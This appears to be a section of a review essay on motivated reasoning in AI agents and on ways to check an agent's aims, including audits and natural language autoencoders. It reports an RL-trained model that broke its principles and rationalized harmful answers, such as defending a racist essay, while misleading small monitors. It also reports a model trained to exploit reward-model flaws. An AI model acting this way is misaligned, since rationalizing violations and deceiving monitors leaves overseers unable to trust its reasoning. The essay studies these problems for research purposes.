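A model can invent reasons for its answers even when its training data contains no invented reasons. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests, or to favor one side of a choice, such as the safe or the risky option. They gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify its answers. In one case, it argued that a racist essay would benefit society because the anger the essay caused would raise awareness of racism.

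Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning because the text could be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though the process was flawed. For example, a household agent with a strong habit of stopping at the fridge might argue that a cold cup is easier to find there than in a cabinet. If that argument led it to stop there, its explanation would be faithful, but the user would still have a cup in the wrong place.

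Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). As a check, one of the researchers scored 50 examples from one setting, and 46 of those scores were within a point of the model's. The model's scores therefore seem fairly reliable, at least in that setting. Small models that monitored the reasoning for violations were misled more often as training went on.

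The prompts may have encouraged the motivated reasoning. In most of the settings, the model had to give the answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which could lead it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll only told the model to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. They did not use relabeled data, but their results suggest that a conflict between a model's habits and its instructions can be enough to produce rationalizations. Relabeling could create such a conflict if it leaves an agent with habits that don't suit its next task.

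### How a reason written afterwards can become true

A reason can be good even if the agent never had it. "Putting the mug in the fridge will cool it" is true no matter who thinks of it, and a model that learns it may do better next time. Cushman defended human rationalization on similar grounds. Peng and colleagues' results provide some support. On an open-ended benchmark, ordinary forward reasoning scored 45.2, the best of three forward attempts scored 46.7, and backward reasoning with outlines from the trained writer scored 55.1. Backward reasoning without outlines scored only 44.0, so the results depend heavily on how the reasons are written.

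ECHO shows how a plan invented afterwards can come to guide behavior. When the researchers gave an agent one of the rewritten plans and asked it to reach the goal, it succeeded in 34 of 40 cases. The agent departed from the plan in four of the six failures, and the plan contained an impossible step in the other two. If the agent later explains that it went north because the star was there according to the plan, the explanation may well be true. Roskies argued the same about people who adopt their own rationalizations.

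Training a model on its reasoning with a changed prompt can make its later reasoning more faithful. Chua, Rees and colleagues' *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, which Cox and colleagues mention, trains a model to give the reasoning it wrote for a neutral question when the question also contains a misleading cue, such as the user's suggested answer. As in relabeling, the training examples pair the reasoning with a prompt that did not produce it, but here the model learns to ignore a cue that it would otherwise have followed without admitting it. AgentHER's pairs may instead teach a model that its thoughts need not fit the request, so the effect of changing a prompt depends on what the new pairing teaches.

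Models can also learn to describe tendencies that training gave them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on risky economic choices or on insecure code, using data that never described the behavior. Afterwards, the models could describe themselves as risk-seeking or as writing insecure code. A relabeled agent might likewise report that it tends to leave things in fridges. This general knowledge would be useful to a developer, but it would not show what the agent was trying to do with a particular mug.

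### Checking an aim without relying on the explanation

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about language models that explain human choices, but its proposed tests suit agents too. Wang's concern is that a system can predict a choice and give a convincing reason for it without any information about why the person made it. A claim to explain a choice therefore has to specify what it is about, such as a preference or a rule for deciding, and the evidence has to rule out the possibility that the system is only producing a plausible story. One test compares the explanation with reasons written by a model given only the choice. Others withhold the outcome or replace it with a different one, and check whether the explanation changes too.

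In the kitchen example, a second model would read the agent's actions and the result, but not the original request or the agent's thoughts, and write reasons for each step. If these reasons predicted the agent's behavior with the next cup as well as its own thoughts did, those thoughts would provide no special evidence about its aim.

Interventions inside the network can provide stronger evidence. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take as their standard an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misidentified the activity, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. The test does not depend on the model's account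 of itself, but it takes a lot of human work to prepare for each prompt. It also relies on a second network that may imitate the original imperfectly.

Audits look for aims that a model may not disclose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what it had learned to pursue. Three teams succeeded, using the model's internal activity, its behavior and its training data. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed. Relabeling would add a difficulty for auditors, because the agent's training data would list the new requests as if they were the original ones.

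Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, may offer a quicker way to inspect a model's internal activity. One copy of the model turns some of that activity into a short English description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld report that the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in activity for three Claude models, and that each autoencoder read only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

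Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what the state does, just as a license plate identifies a car without showing where the driver is going. A description that mentions a wish to fill the fridge might allow a good reconstruction only because it contains the words "mug" and "fridge". The describing model also began its training on summaries of the text preceding each piece of activity, so it might name an aim because the aim appears in the prompt, rather than because the agent is acting on it.

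The developers' more convincing results combined the descriptions with interventions. Before a rhyming line, the tool described an intention to end with "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the model's activity from both versions, and added the difference to its actual activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect the state to the behavior but doubt that the results show what kind of state it is. In another case, the developers changed a description of what earned a reward, and the model's choice changed too. They took this as evidence of a belief, but the change might have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt.

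The same procedure could test a household agent that has just put a mug in the fridge. If the tool described the agent's aim as storing the mug there, a developer could change "fridge" to "cabinet" in the description and see whether the agent took the mug out again. If it did, the altered state would have affected the agent's behavior. The developer would still need the original request to tell whether the agent had been given the wrong errand or had lost track of the right one.
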